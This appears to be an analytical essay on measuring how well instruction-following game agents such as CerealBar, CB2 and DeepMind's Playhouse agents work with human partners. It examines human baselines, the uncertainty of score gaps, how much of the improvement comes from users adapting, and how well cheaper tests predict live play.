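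Instruction length is therefore a poor measure of how well partners work together. Experienced instructors in the assembly studies wrote less because the builder already knew the towers, whereas CerealBar leaders wrote less to the agent because it was unreliable or, in at least one case, because it could see the whole map. Suhr and Artzi later studied CerealBar games with agents that improved from round to round. Instruction length stayed at about 8.6 tokens, and leaders asked for several cards at once even less often than before, so they did not change in the way that leaders in human pairs did.

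Players also learn different things from experience in the two settings. Maeda and colleagues found that the vocabularies of different pairs diverged over the online session as each pair settled on its own names. A new builder, human or not, would have to guess what some of those names meant. If a researcher swapped an agent into an established pair, the fair human baseline would therefore be another newcomer, not the original partner. CerealBar's server matched players at random, so they mostly learned how to play the game with anyone in the community.

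### Which humans count as "human level"

The agent's 6.2 points look very different next to different groups of human pairs:

| Human games | Mean score | Agent's 6.2 points in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth in the analysis by Effenberger and colleagues | 3.8 | 2.4 higher |
| All training games | 7.9 | 1.7 lower |
| Last tenth in the analysis by Effenberger and colleagues | 12.3 | 6.1 lower |
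| Live test with human followers | 12.7 | 6.5 lower |

The same agent could be reported as surpassing human performance if the first row is the baseline, or as reaching about half of human performance if the last row is.

The last row is the right one for the score gap, because it comes from the only test in which both kinds of follower played over the same period. The first row doesn't show that the agent followed better than a human beginner. Most people in the early games were new to both roles, so the 3.8 reflects inexperienced leaders as well as inexperienced followers, whereas the agent's leaders in the live test may have had much more practice. A fair comparison would give the agent and the beginner the same leaders. The data from Effenberger and colleagues can't provide this comparison, because the server assigned roles at random and people improved at both roles at the same time.

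Suhr and colleagues call the players in the live test only "workers" and don't say whether they were experts or novices, so their experience has to be inferred. By the end of data collection, 95 people were in the expert group and 169 were not. Becoming an expert required only a game or so in each role and evidence of having understood the rules. Novices normally played with other novices, so it matters a good deal which group the live players came from.

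The scores suggest that the human pairs were mostly experienced. Their mean of 12.7 is slightly above the mean for the last tenth of the training games, and the best live game scored 20 points, one more than the best training game. If a quarter of the human pairs had been beginners who averaged 3.8, the others would have needed to average 15.7 to reach 12.7 overall, well above any average in the earlier data. Most likely, the agent scored 6.5 points less than practised human followers, and the gap to beginners with the same leaders would have been smaller by an unknown amount.

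If the leaders were experienced, they had learned over many games what human followers could do, how much to put in an instruction and when to plan ahead. But most were probably playing with this agent for the first time, and had to discover its weaknesses during games that a bad start could cut short.

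## CB2: repeating the live comparison in a rebuilt game

Sharf and colleagues repeated the live comparison in 2023 with a new agent, new players and CB2, their rebuilt version of CerealBar. Pairs averaged 3.15 points when a person led the agent and 6.69 when a person led another person. Pairs with the agent therefore scored 47% as much as human pairs, close to the 49% in the 2019 test. Human pairs again scored higher, but the similarity between the two percentages doesn't mean much, because the maps, the agent and the players had all changed.

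### What changed

The rules are largely the same as in the 2019 game. Sharf and colleagues wrote the software from scratch so that other researchers could run their own studies with it. They also grouped the houses on the maps into towns and varied their roof colours and number of floors, which gives leaders more to describe.

The new agent was a Decision Transformer, a type of neural network that treats a game as a sequence and predicts the next action. It learned by copying human followers in 185 games, after Sharf and colleagues had removed poor ones, such as those in which the leader cancelled more than 20% of instructions. Unlike the 2019 agent, it had only a partial view of the map, so leaders could no longer direct the follower to a card outside its view just by naming the card.

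The agent also received only the current instruction, so it could not refer to earlier ones. If a leader types "no, the other one", a human follower can look back at the previous instruction to work out which card the leader means.

Leaders in CB2 can cancel instructions. Suhr and Artzi had already added a similar button to CerealBar and asked leaders to use it only when they expected a mistake that would be hard to correct. The button helps more with a weak follower than with a strong one, so the gap between agents and human followers would probably have been wider under the 2019 rules, which didn't include it.

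New players now started as followers. They took a tutorial and a quiz, then waited in a follower-only queue. Those who did well for several games could take a longer tutorial and qualify as leaders. By default, the server paired experienced leaders with novice followers. If both players could lead, it made the one with the higher recent scores the leader.

Under this system, human followers were often the less experienced partner, which lowers the human baseline. But human pairs may also have had better leaders than the agent did, because the server could choose the leader from two people only when both players were human. If leaders' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the better of two randomly chosen leaders would be about 0.8 points above average. The paper doesn't report how the pairing rule was combined with the random assignment, so it is unclear which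 effect was larger.

The human baseline was stable. Human pairs averaged 6.42 points in the games collected for training and 6.69 in the comparison, a difference well within chance. Their scores did not show the steep rise that Effenberger and colleagues found in CerealBar.

### The uncertainty of the gap

Sharf and colleagues ran 188 games with the agent and 187 with human followers, side by side and with random assignment. They report average scores of 3.15 ± 3.29 for the agent and 6.69 ± 4.51 for the human followers. They don't say what the ± means, but it has to be the standard deviation of single games. If 4.51 were the standard error of the mean, the standard deviation of single games would be about 62 points (4.51 × √187), and if it were half of a 95% interval, the standard deviation would be about 31. Both are too large, since the best game in the 2019 live test scored 20.

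The ± in CB2's results is easy to misread because Suhr and Artzi use the same symbol for a confidence interval. Their 3.3 ± 0.2 describes how precisely they know an average, so the small range doesn't mean that their games were more alike than those in CB2.

The difference between the means is 3.54 points, and its standard error is

√(4.51²/187 + 3.29²/188) ≈ 0.41

The 95% interval is therefore about 2.7 to 4.3 points, if the games are independent.

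Scores from individual games overlap much more than this interval might suggest. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen game with a human follower would outscore a randomly chosen game with the agent only about three times in four. The agent's scores are skewed, however, because they can't fall below zero and their standard deviation is larger than their mean. A typical game with the agent probably scored below the mean of 3.15, with a few good games pulling the mean up.

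The games are also unlikely to be independent, because the same workers could play repeatedly. If each leader plays m games, all with the same kind of follower, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between two games with the same leader. Sharf and colleagues don't report how many workers took part. With eight games per leader and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.4, and the interval widens to about 2.3 to 4.8.

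The correction can be larger than that. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which accounting for repeated sampling of the same test item more than tripled the standard errors. Tripling the standard error in CB2 would give an interval of about 1.1 to 5.9. That interval still excludes zero, so the agent was almost certainly a worse partner than the human followers, but the size of the gap would be quite uncertain.

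If the same leaders played with both kinds of follower, the widening would be smaller, because a leader's general skill would raise both means and mostly cancel out of the difference between them. But leaders would still differ in how badly they coped with the agent, and human followers might also appear in several games.

A statistical model can estimate these effects from the data. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI assistants, included random effects for each participant and each question. The equivalent in CB2 would be random effects for leaders and human followers. The project's code repository, *Cereal Bar V2*, offers all 560 games for download, including the training games, so fitting such a model should be possible if the anonymised records still show which games had the same players.

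### Points per game and points per instruction

Dividing the total points by the number of instructions gives the agent a better result than comparing scores per game:

| Measure | Human follower | Agent | Agent as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per game | 6.69 | 3.15 | 47% |
| Instructions per game | 18.2 | 15.3 | 84% |
| Points per instruction | 0.37 | 0.21 | 56% |
| Points per 100 tokens of instructions | 3.1 | 2.1 | 68% |

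The third row is based on about 1,251 points from 3,404 instructions with human followers, and 592 points from 2,869 instructions with the agent. The first three percentages are consistent, since the agent's games had 84% as many instructions and 56% as many points per instruction, which gives 47% as many points.

The 47% probably makes the agent look too weak, because the extra turns widen the gap as they did in the 2019 test.

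The 56% avoids some of this problem, but it counts an instruction to collect two cards the same as one to turn around. Leaders wrote shorter instructions to the agent, so they may have asked for less each time. But a leader who has to repeat a failed request uses two instructions for one task. The figure also depends on how much the leader does, since a leader who sends one instruction and collects the other two cards alone gets a full point from that instruction, even though the follower did only a third of the work.

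Counting tokens instead of instructions raises the agent's share to 68%, but this isn't the true figure either, because an efficient leader can describe an easy task in few words and a frustrated leader can stop writing and fetch the cards.

Long games also dominate any total across games. Effenberger and colleagues avoided this in their analysis of language by first averaging over the instructions within each game, so that every game counted equally. For CB2, the simplest fair measure might be each pair's score after the turns that every pair gets at the start. Extra turns could not affect it, and nobody would have to decide what counts as one instruction. But it would cover only the opening of each game, when leaders are still getting to know the follower.

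### Did leaders know who was following?

Leaders wrote an average of 9.6 tokens per instruction to the agent and 11.7 to human followers. They used 542 different words with the agent and 728 with humans, but they also wrote only about 69% as many tokens in total to the agent. Vocabulary grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so the smaller total alone would reduce 728 words to about 605, which is about two thirds of the drop.

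Leaders also used exclamations like "oops" and "shoot", and informal expressions like "btw", "lol" and "chill", more often with human followers than with agents. Words of praise such as "awesome" and "wonderful" appeared only in games between people.

Deselections also made up a larger share of card selections in games with the agent. The share was 16.5% for followers and 12.7% for leaders, compared with just under 9% for both roles in human pairs.

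Sharf and colleagues conclude from these differences that leaders could infer fairly consistently which kind of partner they had. Some of the differences could simply reflect the agent's weaker play. A leader has to deselect a wrong card whoever picked it up, so deselections mainly show that the agent made more mistakes. Shorter instructions are a sensible response to any unreliable follower, and a follower who fails often also gets less praise. The informal language is better evidence, because leaders have little reason to type "lol" to a program, even one that plays well. None of these differences shows how many leaders guessed correctly, or how early in the game.

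Asking the players whether they thought their partner was a person or an AI would have been more direct. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), participants played 50 rounds of a communication game with one or the other, and the instructions used the neutral word "partner". After the last round, participants said which they thought they had played with, how confident they were and why. Asking at the end meant that the question could not make them suspicious during the game.

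Some AI partners are much harder to recognise than an agent that walks around a map and ignores instructions. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people correctly identified AI teammates 30.8% of the time and mistook human teammates for AI 27.6% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart.

### What hiding the partner's identity achieves

Hiding the follower's identity means that leaders write their first instructions without knowing whether the follower is a human or an agent, even if they soon guess correctly. These instructions also provide a check on the experiment, because leaders should write the same kind of instruction to humans and agents before the follower has moved. If they don't, something other than the follower's moves has revealed its identity.

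Waiting time is one possibility, since an agent is always available and a human partner may not be. Suhr and Artzi told leaders that the follower was automated and to expect a quick connection. In the study of communication conventions, people had to wait for a random time before playing with the AI, to imitate the search for a human partner.

Hiding the agent's identity works less well when people play repeatedly, because a leader who has already played with the agent may recognise its habits within a turn or two of the next game. First games and later games are therefore worth analysing separately.

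Once leaders recognise the agent, the score gap includes their reaction to playing with a program as well as the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent understands difficult instructions but turns in an odd, mechanical way. A leader might conclude that it is a bot and give it only easy tasks, so the pair scores less than it could have. The lost points are a real effect of using that agent, but improving its understanding of language would not address their cause.

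To separate the two effects, researchers would have to tell some leaders that the agent was human and others that it was a program, much as Harrell and Traeger did with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the agent would be the same, any difference in score would come from the leaders' beliefs. The method depends on leaders believing what they are told, and those told the agent is human may stop believing it if the agent keeps walking into the same tree.

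### How much could a leader score alone?

The agent averaged 3.15 points, more than the one or two sets that Sharf and colleagues think a player could complete alone, so leaders benefited from having it, at least on average.

The estimate also changes the comparison with human followers. If a leader would score s points alone, the agent's contribution as a share of a human follower's is

(3.15 − s) / (6.69 − s)

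This is 47% if the leader would score nothing alone, 38% if the leader would score one point and 25% if two. The two lower figures may be too pessimistic, because a leader playing alone would need favourable cards to complete one or two sets.

The average also hides differences between games. The leader almost certainly needed the agent's help to score five points. In a game that ended with one or two, the leader might have done as well alone, or better if the agent kept selecting the wrong cards. Scores varied widely around the mean of 3.15, so many games probably ended with scores that low.

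Studies of household tasks and of a shared maze have measured solo baselines directly, but the solo baseline for CB2 is only an estimate. The same leaders could play some games without sending instructions, with the same turn rules and payment per point, to measure it.

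## Eleven rounds of retraining: separating a better agent from better-adapted users

The live tests of 2019 and 2023 each compared one fixed agent with human followers. Researchers can also put an agent into live games, retrain it on what happened there, and repeat the cycle many times. If the scores rise, the agent may have improved, or the people may have learned how to use it. In the notation from the first section, the rise over eleven rounds is

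S(f₁₁, L₁₁) − S(f₁, L₁)

where f₁ and f₁₁ are the first and last agents, and L₁ and L₁₁ are the leaders at the beginning and at the end. People can certainly learn a lot: human pairs in CerealBar more than tripled their average score during data collection, with no AI involved.

Suhr and Artzi ran eleven rounds of retraining in CerealBar, with human leaders and an agent as the follower. They collected 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions for about $16,000, then redeployed the first agent to see how much the users had changed.

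### Training on button presses

Leaders could press a "good" or "bad" button at any moment while the agent moved, and a reboot button to abort an instruction. They knew their feedback would train the agent. The first agent had learned from 456 recorded games between people.

Each positive press counts as +1 and each negative press as −1. The reward for an action is the sign of the sum of the presses that arrive before the next action begins, after a correction of 0.2 seconds for human reaction time:

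rᵢ = sign of Σ fⱼ, over all presses j with wᵢ < tⱼ − 0.2 ≤ wᵢ₊₁

Here wᵢ is when action i starts, and tⱼ is when press j occurs. Two positive presses and one negative press give a reward of +1. One positive press and one negative press cancel out, and the action is not used for training.

Leaders gave feedback on 63% of actions, partly because a leader may want to see where the agent is heading before judging a turn. An action without a reward was therefore usually given the reward of the next action that had one, if that was within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82%, and about 7% of the rewards were wrong, no more than before.

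After each round, Suhr and Artzi trained the agent from scratch on all the data so far, and treated every human action in the original recordings as having a reward of +1. Each example moves the network's parameters in the direction

c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o)

where π(a | x, o) is the probability that the network gives to action a, given instruction x and observation o. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The factor c is the action's current probability divided by its probability under the agent that took it, with a maximum of 1 (for the human recordings, c is always 1). Without this factor, an action that had already become very unlikely would produce larger and larger updates. The method is a "contextual bandit", which means that it considers only the immediate reward for each action and ignores later consequences.

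### Measuring accuracy

Workers judged 800 instructions per round, all of which the agent had finished. Leaders mostly rebooted the agent when it was going wrong, so Suhr and Artzi adjusted the result to count reboots as failures:

accuracy = share of judged instructions that were correct × finished / (finished + rebooted)

On this measure, accuracy rose from 66.7% in the first round to 82.1% in the last, with slower progress after the sixth round. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points.

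Roughly a third of the 15.4-point rise in corrected accuracy is due to fewer reboots. Leaders rebooted 15.2% of instructions in the first round and 8.7% in the last, which implies that accuracy on finished instructions rose from about 79% to 90%. Leaders may have become more patient, but that alone would not raise accuracy much, because most of the failures they no longer aborted would appear in the judged sample instead.

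Leaders also rated the follower more highly. In the last round, they agreed after 59.8% of games that it had completed all its tasks, compared with 27.7% in the first. This increase doesn't show which partner changed, because a leader who has learned to ask for easier things will also be more satisfied.

### Putting the first agent back into play

After the final round, Suhr and Artzi deployed the first and last agents side by side. Each game used one of the two at random, and leaders did not know which. They played 571 games with 7,784 instructions. The accuracies were:

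| | Leaders in round 1 | Leaders after round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 66.7% | 70.4% |
| Last agent | Not tested | 83.6% |

Suhr and Artzi attribute the first agent's gain of 3.7 points to the users, because the agent itself had not changed. That gain is 22% of the whole 16.9-point rise, from 66.7% to 83.6%, or 24% of the 15.4-point rise from the original rounds. Suhr and Artzi put the users' share at "roughly 20%".

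The other 13.2 points are the difference between the two agents when paired with the same pool of leaders. This is a better estimate of the agent's improvement than the 15.4 points in the paper's abstract, which also include whatever the users had learned.

The users' share is less certain than the agent's. Workers judged 400 instructions for this comparison. If that means 400 per agent, each difference has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 4 points. The agent's 13.2 points are then clearly not due to chance, but the users' 3.7 points could be close to zero or nearly 8.

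A second experiment supports a real gain of about 4 points. Suhr and Artzi trained a new starting agent on the same recordings and with the same method as the first, and it scored 70.6% in its opening round. This is almost the same as the first agent's score with experienced leaders, and many of the workers were probably the same people.

That experiment also compared several training methods over five rounds. All the agents were in play at once, and each worker cycled through them in random order, so general learning by the users affected every agent and mostly cancelled out of the comparison. In the fourth round, for example, an agent trained without the negative presses reached 76.8%, compared with 81.0% for one trained with them.

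### The combination nobody tested

The split into 3.7 and 13.2 points assumes that what the leaders had learned would help both agents equally. Some of it, such as planning shorter routes, probably would. But leaders may also have learned which phrases the later agents understood, which would raise the last agent's result without helping the first. The agent's share of the gain would then include all of that benefit. Leaders may also have forgotten habits that worked with the first agent, in which case its 70.4% understates how much they had learned in general.

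Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, show how large the missing part can be. In their experiment with 1,893 people, participants had to write prompts that made an image generator reproduce a target picture. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, assigned at random. Each prompt stood alone, so the researchers could run it again on the other model and fill in all four combinations. The table shows the gain in similarity to the target, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2:

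| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

About half of the full gain came from the better model and half from the prompts people wrote for it. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer, but these prompts made no significant difference on the old model, which couldn't use the extra detail. A researcher who only put the old model back into use would have estimated the users' share at 12% (0.0020 out of 0.0164) instead of nearly half.

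The error is probably smaller in CerealBar. Jahani and colleagues reran fixed prompts, but a CerealBar leader given the first agent could notice its mistakes and go back to simpler requests within the same game.

The missing condition in CerealBar is leaders with no experience playing with the last agent. The games would be fairly cheap, at an average of $2.91 each, but a leader counts as new for only a game or two. At two games per person, a group half the size of the control would need more than 140 new workers, and Suhr and Artzi had qualified only 108 in total. They list the effect of completely new users as an open question.

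The first round has a similar problem. A worker could play about eight games in it, so the 66.7% already includes whatever leaders learned in their first few games. The control can therefore detect only the slower learning after that.

### What leaders asked the agent to do

Instructions stayed at about 8.6 tokens throughout, but their content changed:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
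| Instructions that mention no card to collect | 12.0% | 7.7% |
| Instructions for one card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
| Instructions for several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Instructions that refer to an object, such as a tree | 17.9% | 13.5% |
| Follower's steps per set | 14.8 | 15.3 |
| Leader's steps per set | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Leaders left more of the walking to the agent, whose share of the steps rose from about 60% to 63%. They also asked for single cards more often.

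Fewer multi-card instructions make the agent's job easier, but this can explain only a little of the rise in accuracy. Even if the agent had failed on every multi-card instruction and succeeded on every other one, the fall in the share of multi-card instructions from 6.5% to 3.7% would have added only 2.8 points.

In other settings, users can change their tasks enough to reverse a ranking. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example with an old and a new language model that write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the new model's drafts are much more often excellent, so most of its users go on to request a difficult email. The new model produces a usable draft for 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the old one. Over two requests, however, the new model's success rate is only 81%, compared with 87% for the old one, because its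 users have attempted harder tasks.

Li also writes that users who have learned not to give a model certain tasks may never find out that its successor can do them. This could have happened with multi-card instructions in CerealBar. Leaders had nearly stopped giving them by the last round, so the agent's ability to follow them hardly affected its accuracy.

To compare the agents on fixed tasks, Suhr and Artzi also ran them on the 2019 development recordings with a stricter measure. An instruction scores zero if the cards are wrong and 1/(1 + d) if they are right, where d is the distance between the agent's final position and the human follower's. An agent that gets the right card but stops two spaces away scores 1/3. The average score rose from 39.7% to a peak of 46.4%. All of this gain is due to the agent, because the leaders' instructions were already recorded.

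It is hard to say whether 6.7 points on this measure is a smaller improvement than 13.2 points in live play. The relative gains are similar, at 17% on this measure and 19% in live play. But live failures fell by 45%, while the recorded score's distance from 100% fell by only 11%. The recorded instructions were also longer and written for human followers, while the new training instructions were written for an agent. Li proves that recorded and live comparisons generally converge on different quantities when users adapt, so a larger sample wouldn't necessarily make the two results agree.

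### When the program gives the instructions

*Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (Kojima, Suhr and Artzi, 2021) had earlier reversed the roles in CerealBar, so that the program led and a person followed. A fixed planning procedure chose the cards and routes for both players, and a neural network described the follower's part in words. If more of the plans succeeded over time, the network's instructions might have become clearer, or the followers might have become better at guessing what they meant.

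After each instruction, the follower answered whether they had followed all of it correctly and whether it was grammatical. If either answer was no, the instruction became a negative example for the plan behind it. If both were yes, it became a positive example for the route the follower had actually walked. For example, if the plan was to collect a yellow star but the network wrote "yellow triangle" and the follower collected the triangle, the network learned that its sentence was a good description of a walk to the triangle.

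Over 14 rounds and 27,031 instructions, the share of plans that followers completed rose from 44.7% to 79.3%, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 10.4 points.

In the last round, Kojima and colleagues assigned each game at random to one of three networks. The unchanged first network reached 45.1%, almost exactly its original result, while the last network reached 79.4%. Later networks had also gone through many more training updates because their data sets were larger. To control for this separate confound, Kojima and colleagues trained the third network on the original data alone for as many updates as the last network. It reached 49.6%, so most of the improvement required the new data.

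The flat result for the first network doesn't rule out that followers had adapted to the later ones. Among 100 faulty instructions sampled from each round, the number that left out necessary details rose from 8 to 26, although faulty instructions became much rarer overall. Kojima and colleagues suggest that people may make up for missing details by exploring. A follower who has learned to look for unmentioned cards would do better with the last network, but little better with the first, whose most common fault was naming the wrong cards.

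### A language model that learns from replies

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) used the same control with a pretrained model that handles text and images. A person sees ten abstract shapes and describes three to five of them over several messages, and the model has to select exactly those shapes. Each player has ten turns.

This game has no feedback buttons, so an untrained copy of the model infers from the person's next message whether they approved of the last selection. "Try again" counts as negative feedback, and moving on to the next shape counts as positive. The most successful version trained only on the selections with positive feedback.

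The agent's share of games won rose from 31.4% to 81.9% over six rounds of retraining. Chen and colleagues put the first model back into play in the last round, and it won 33.0%, a gain of 1.6 points over its original result. With about 330 games in each group, the 95% interval around that gain is about 7 points either side, so general learning by the users could account for at most about 9 points of the agent's 50-point rise.

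The users had changed their language, though. Their messages to the first model shrank from 8.8 to 8.2 tokens and their vocabulary by about 10%, but the model won hardly any more games. Chen and colleagues also ran 50 games with human listeners, who won all of them and averaged 4.6 turns per game, compared with 6.7 for the last model. After all the training, the last model still scored 18 points below the human listeners.

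The three controls used different measures, but they can be compared in how much the first model gained:

| Game and the person's role | Measure | First model at the start | First model at the end | Last model at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerealBar, person leads | Instructions carried out | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% |
| CerealBar, person follows | Plans completed | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% |
| Shape selection, person describes | Games won | 31.4% | 33.0% | 81.9% |

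The largest gain occurred in the only study where people chose the tasks. A CerealBar leader who finds that the agent can't handle two cards at once can stop asking for two. In the other two studies, the planner or the game set the task, and people could change only how they worded or interpreted the messages. Freedom to choose tasks may explain the difference, but the evidence is weak because it depends on a gain of 3.7 points that could be partly due to chance. Researchers could test this directly by giving some CerealBar leaders a fixed list of cards to delegate.

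## DeepMind's Playhouse: which cheaper tests predict live results

In DeepMind's Playhouse, a simulated 3D house full of toys, furniture and household objects, the leader can set almost any task or ask any question. CerealBar leaders can also decide what to delegate, but every task there involves walking around and collecting cards. Requests from real Playhouse games include lifting a boat in the pantry, building a tower of tissue rolls and saying where the pink ball is. The follower walks around, moves objects and types answers.

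The leader and follower get no points, because nobody could write a program that recognises success at every task a leader might invent. In one game between two people, the leader looked at a red toy aeroplane and asked the follower to lift the object next to the magenta table. The follower lifted a blue keyboard, which was also near the table. The keyboard fit the instruction, but a program that checked for the aeroplane would have recorded a failure.

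People therefore have to judge success, which makes testing slow and expensive. Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind tried several cheaper tests and checked whether they ranked agents in the same order as live play.

### A close match in 2020

The first check, in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, used an earlier version of the house called the Playroom. In the live test, a person received a prompt, such as asking the other player to lift something, then looked around and typed a suitable instruction. The person ended the episode once the agent had succeeded or clearly failed, and raters later judged the recording. The researchers collected 27,895 episodes across four agents.

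In the faster test, called observational evaluation, the simulator rebuilt a room from a saved game between two people, then replayed the leader's words and movements while the agent played the follower. Raters judged videos of these episodes in the same way as the live ones, and could skip through them much faster than anyone could play. The researchers collected around 10,000 judged episodes per agent.

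The best agent succeeded in 59.0% of live episodes and 57.0% of replayed ones. The difference of 2.0 points (95% interval about ±1.4) is probably real but very small. It may be because a live leader can step out of the agent's way, while a replayed leader walks the same path whatever the agent does. Human followers succeeded more than 90% of the time.

In CerealBar, by contrast, the agent scored ten times as many points with live leaders as in a full replay. The Playroom avoided most of that difference because each episode had only one instruction, which the leader typed before the follower had done anything that mattered. Replaying that instruction loses almost nothing, and there are no later instructions for an error to spoil. The researchers also left two prompts out of the replay test, one to hand the leader an object and one to do two things in a row, because both need a leader who responds.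 The close match between replay and live results therefore applies to tasks where the leader had little to do after giving the instruction.

The agents were also easy to rank because their success rates were far apart. Three simpler versions of the best agent succeeded in 20%, 37% and 47% of replayed episodes. A test that ranks these agents correctly could still fail to separate two that are nearly equal.

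### Three cheap tests against live play

In 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* extended the check to more agents and to longer live episodes with several instructions each. It compared live results with three cheaper measures.

The easiest test to run is log probability, which measures the probability the agent assigned to each action that a human follower took in a saved game. A computer can calculate it during training. But human followers do nothing at most moments, and a correct prediction of "do nothing" counts as much as a correct prediction of the one grasp the task depends on. Among the 2020 agents, those trained partly through simulated interaction predicted human actions worse than those that only copied people, yet they followed instructions better.

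In scripted tasks, a researcher writes an instruction, such as putting one object near another, and a program checks the result. These tasks also run automatically, but someone has to decide exactly how high an object must rise to count as lifted. Open questions, like what the follower is looking at, are very hard to score this way.

The third measure is DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, in which people rate videos of the agent continuing a saved human game.

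To compare each measure with live play, the researchers ranked the agents on both and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between agent i's two ranks and there are n agents without ties, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column below converts each correlation into the share of agent pairs that the two tests would put in the same order, where guessing would get 50%. The conversion assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve.

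| Cheaper test | Rank correlation with live results | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 | about 66% |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 | about 73% |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 | about 81% |

The suite would therefore rank about one pair of agents in five differently from live play. Some of these differences are harmless, because the two agents are almost equal or the live result is wrong by chance.

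The reported p-values are consistent with a small sample of about 19 agents, so the 95% intervals are wide: roughly 0.55 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.81, and 0.25 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.64. The suite is probably the best predictor of the three, but its lead over scripted tasks could be much smaller than it appears in the table.

DeepMind's agents also included some that were deliberately weakened, such as one without vision and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. Almost any sensible test would rank these near the bottom, which raises all three correlations. Developers more often have to choose between two good agents, which is where the automatic measures are weakest. Log probabilities differ little among strong agents, and scripted task scores stop tracking live results closely above a certain level of competence.

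Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between agents. If live play halved every gap but kept the agents in the same order, the correlation would still be 1.

### How the Standardised Test Suite works

The suite tests an agent in five steps:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from saved games between people that they have kept out of training. The first version had 160, with ten in each of 16 categories, such as lifting objects or answering yes/no questions.
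2. The simulator replays a game up to a chosen takeover point, often the moment when the leader has given the instruction. Until then, the agent sees what the human follower saw, and the simulator forces it to take the same actions.
3. The agent takes control for a fixed time, while the leader does nothing.
4. The simulator records what happens. It repeats each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 recordings per agent.
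5. People watch the recordings and mark the first success or the first failure. The agent's score is the share of recordings in which it succeeds.

In one scenario, the leader asked the follower to use a pillow to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle. One agent instead picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it, so it had understood some of the words but had not put them together.

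Like cascaded evaluation in CerealBar, the suite starts the agent from a position that human players reached. But the suite gives the agent only one instruction instead of the rest of the game, so the agent's mistakes can't accumulate.

The suite took less than a sixth of the human hours that live evaluation did, or at most about 30 hours for an agent that would otherwise take 183. With 25% fewer annotators, the team could test 5.5 times as many agents per month, and it went on to test more than 500. Choosing the scenarios also takes time, but only once per version.

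The 1,600 recordings are less informative than 1,600 independent ones would be, because the ten attempts at a scenario tend to have similar results, as do games with the same leader in CB2. For an agent that succeeds half of the time, the standard error of the success rate is about 1.3 percentage points if all the recordings are independent, but about 4 points if the ten attempts at each scenario always have the same result.

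The suite can also test agents that are too slow for live play. Many of DeepMind's agents ran at about half of real-time speed, and the one with the best suite score was too large to test live. Testing such agents is useful for research, but their scores don't account for slowness, which a live partner would notice immediately.

The method also requires a simulator that can restore an earlier moment exactly. A real kitchen would be much harder to reset.

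### When the leader stops responding

The suite's main weakness is that the leader does nothing after the handover. The agent can't give the leader an object or talk with them, and nobody corrects it if it heads for the wrong room.

A CerealBar follower that waits for a correction scores badly when tested on a recorded game, and an agent that asks a question scores badly in the suite. If the leader asks for the ball to go in the box, and there is a white ball and a red one, the agent scores better by guessing than by asking which ball the leader means. A developer who selected agents by suite score alone could end up with one that never asks questions.

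The researchers considered testing each turn of a dialogue as a separate scenario. The agent's reply would then always follow a conversation that a human follower had conducted well, so the test would still miss what happens after the agent itself replies badly. They also suggested using a trained agent as the leader, but a simulated partner may not behave like a person.

Agents that carried out single instructions well also tended to do well in five-minute live episodes, but this correlation of 0.81 doesn't show that these omissions are harmless. DeepMind's agents were mostly variants of one design, so their ability to ask for help or accept correction may have varied little. If two agents differed mainly in that ability, the suite could easily rank them wrongly.

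### Are people at 73% or 100%?

Ordinary annotators succeeded in the suite's scenarios about 73% of the time, while experts came close to 100%. The best agents roughly matched the annotators, which left them about 27 points behind the experts. The size of the gap between agents and humans therefore depends on which group is used as the baseline.

To find out why people did so badly, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

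| Cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The player made no attempt | 25 |
| The player was imprecise | 19 |
| The player ran out of time | 13 |
| The player could not control the character | 2 |
| The annotator was too strict | 15 |
| The result was ambiguous | 15 |
| The annotator marked a success as a failure | 11 |

If this sample is typical, problems with the rating account for about 11 of the 27 missing points, and people who didn't try account for almost 7 more. Without these two causes, the human result would be about 91%. That figure is probably a little too high, since annotators must also have marked some failures as successes.

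Correcting only the human score for strict or careless rating would be unfair, because the agents' videos were rated the same way. The 25 empty attempts, however, reflect the players' motivation, and a researcher could reduce their number by paying for success or removing inactive players from the baseline. Either change would raise the human score the agent has to match without making the tasks harder.

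The average annotator baseline is a reasonable stand-in for the partner someone might get from the same pool of workers. The expert baseline shows that nearly all the tasks are possible, so an agent at 73% still has plenty of room to improve.

### An agent trained on human judgements

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) started with an agent that copied human followers and trained it further on people's opinions of its play. Raters watched recorded episodes and marked the moments when the follower made progress or went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks in 364,690 episodes.

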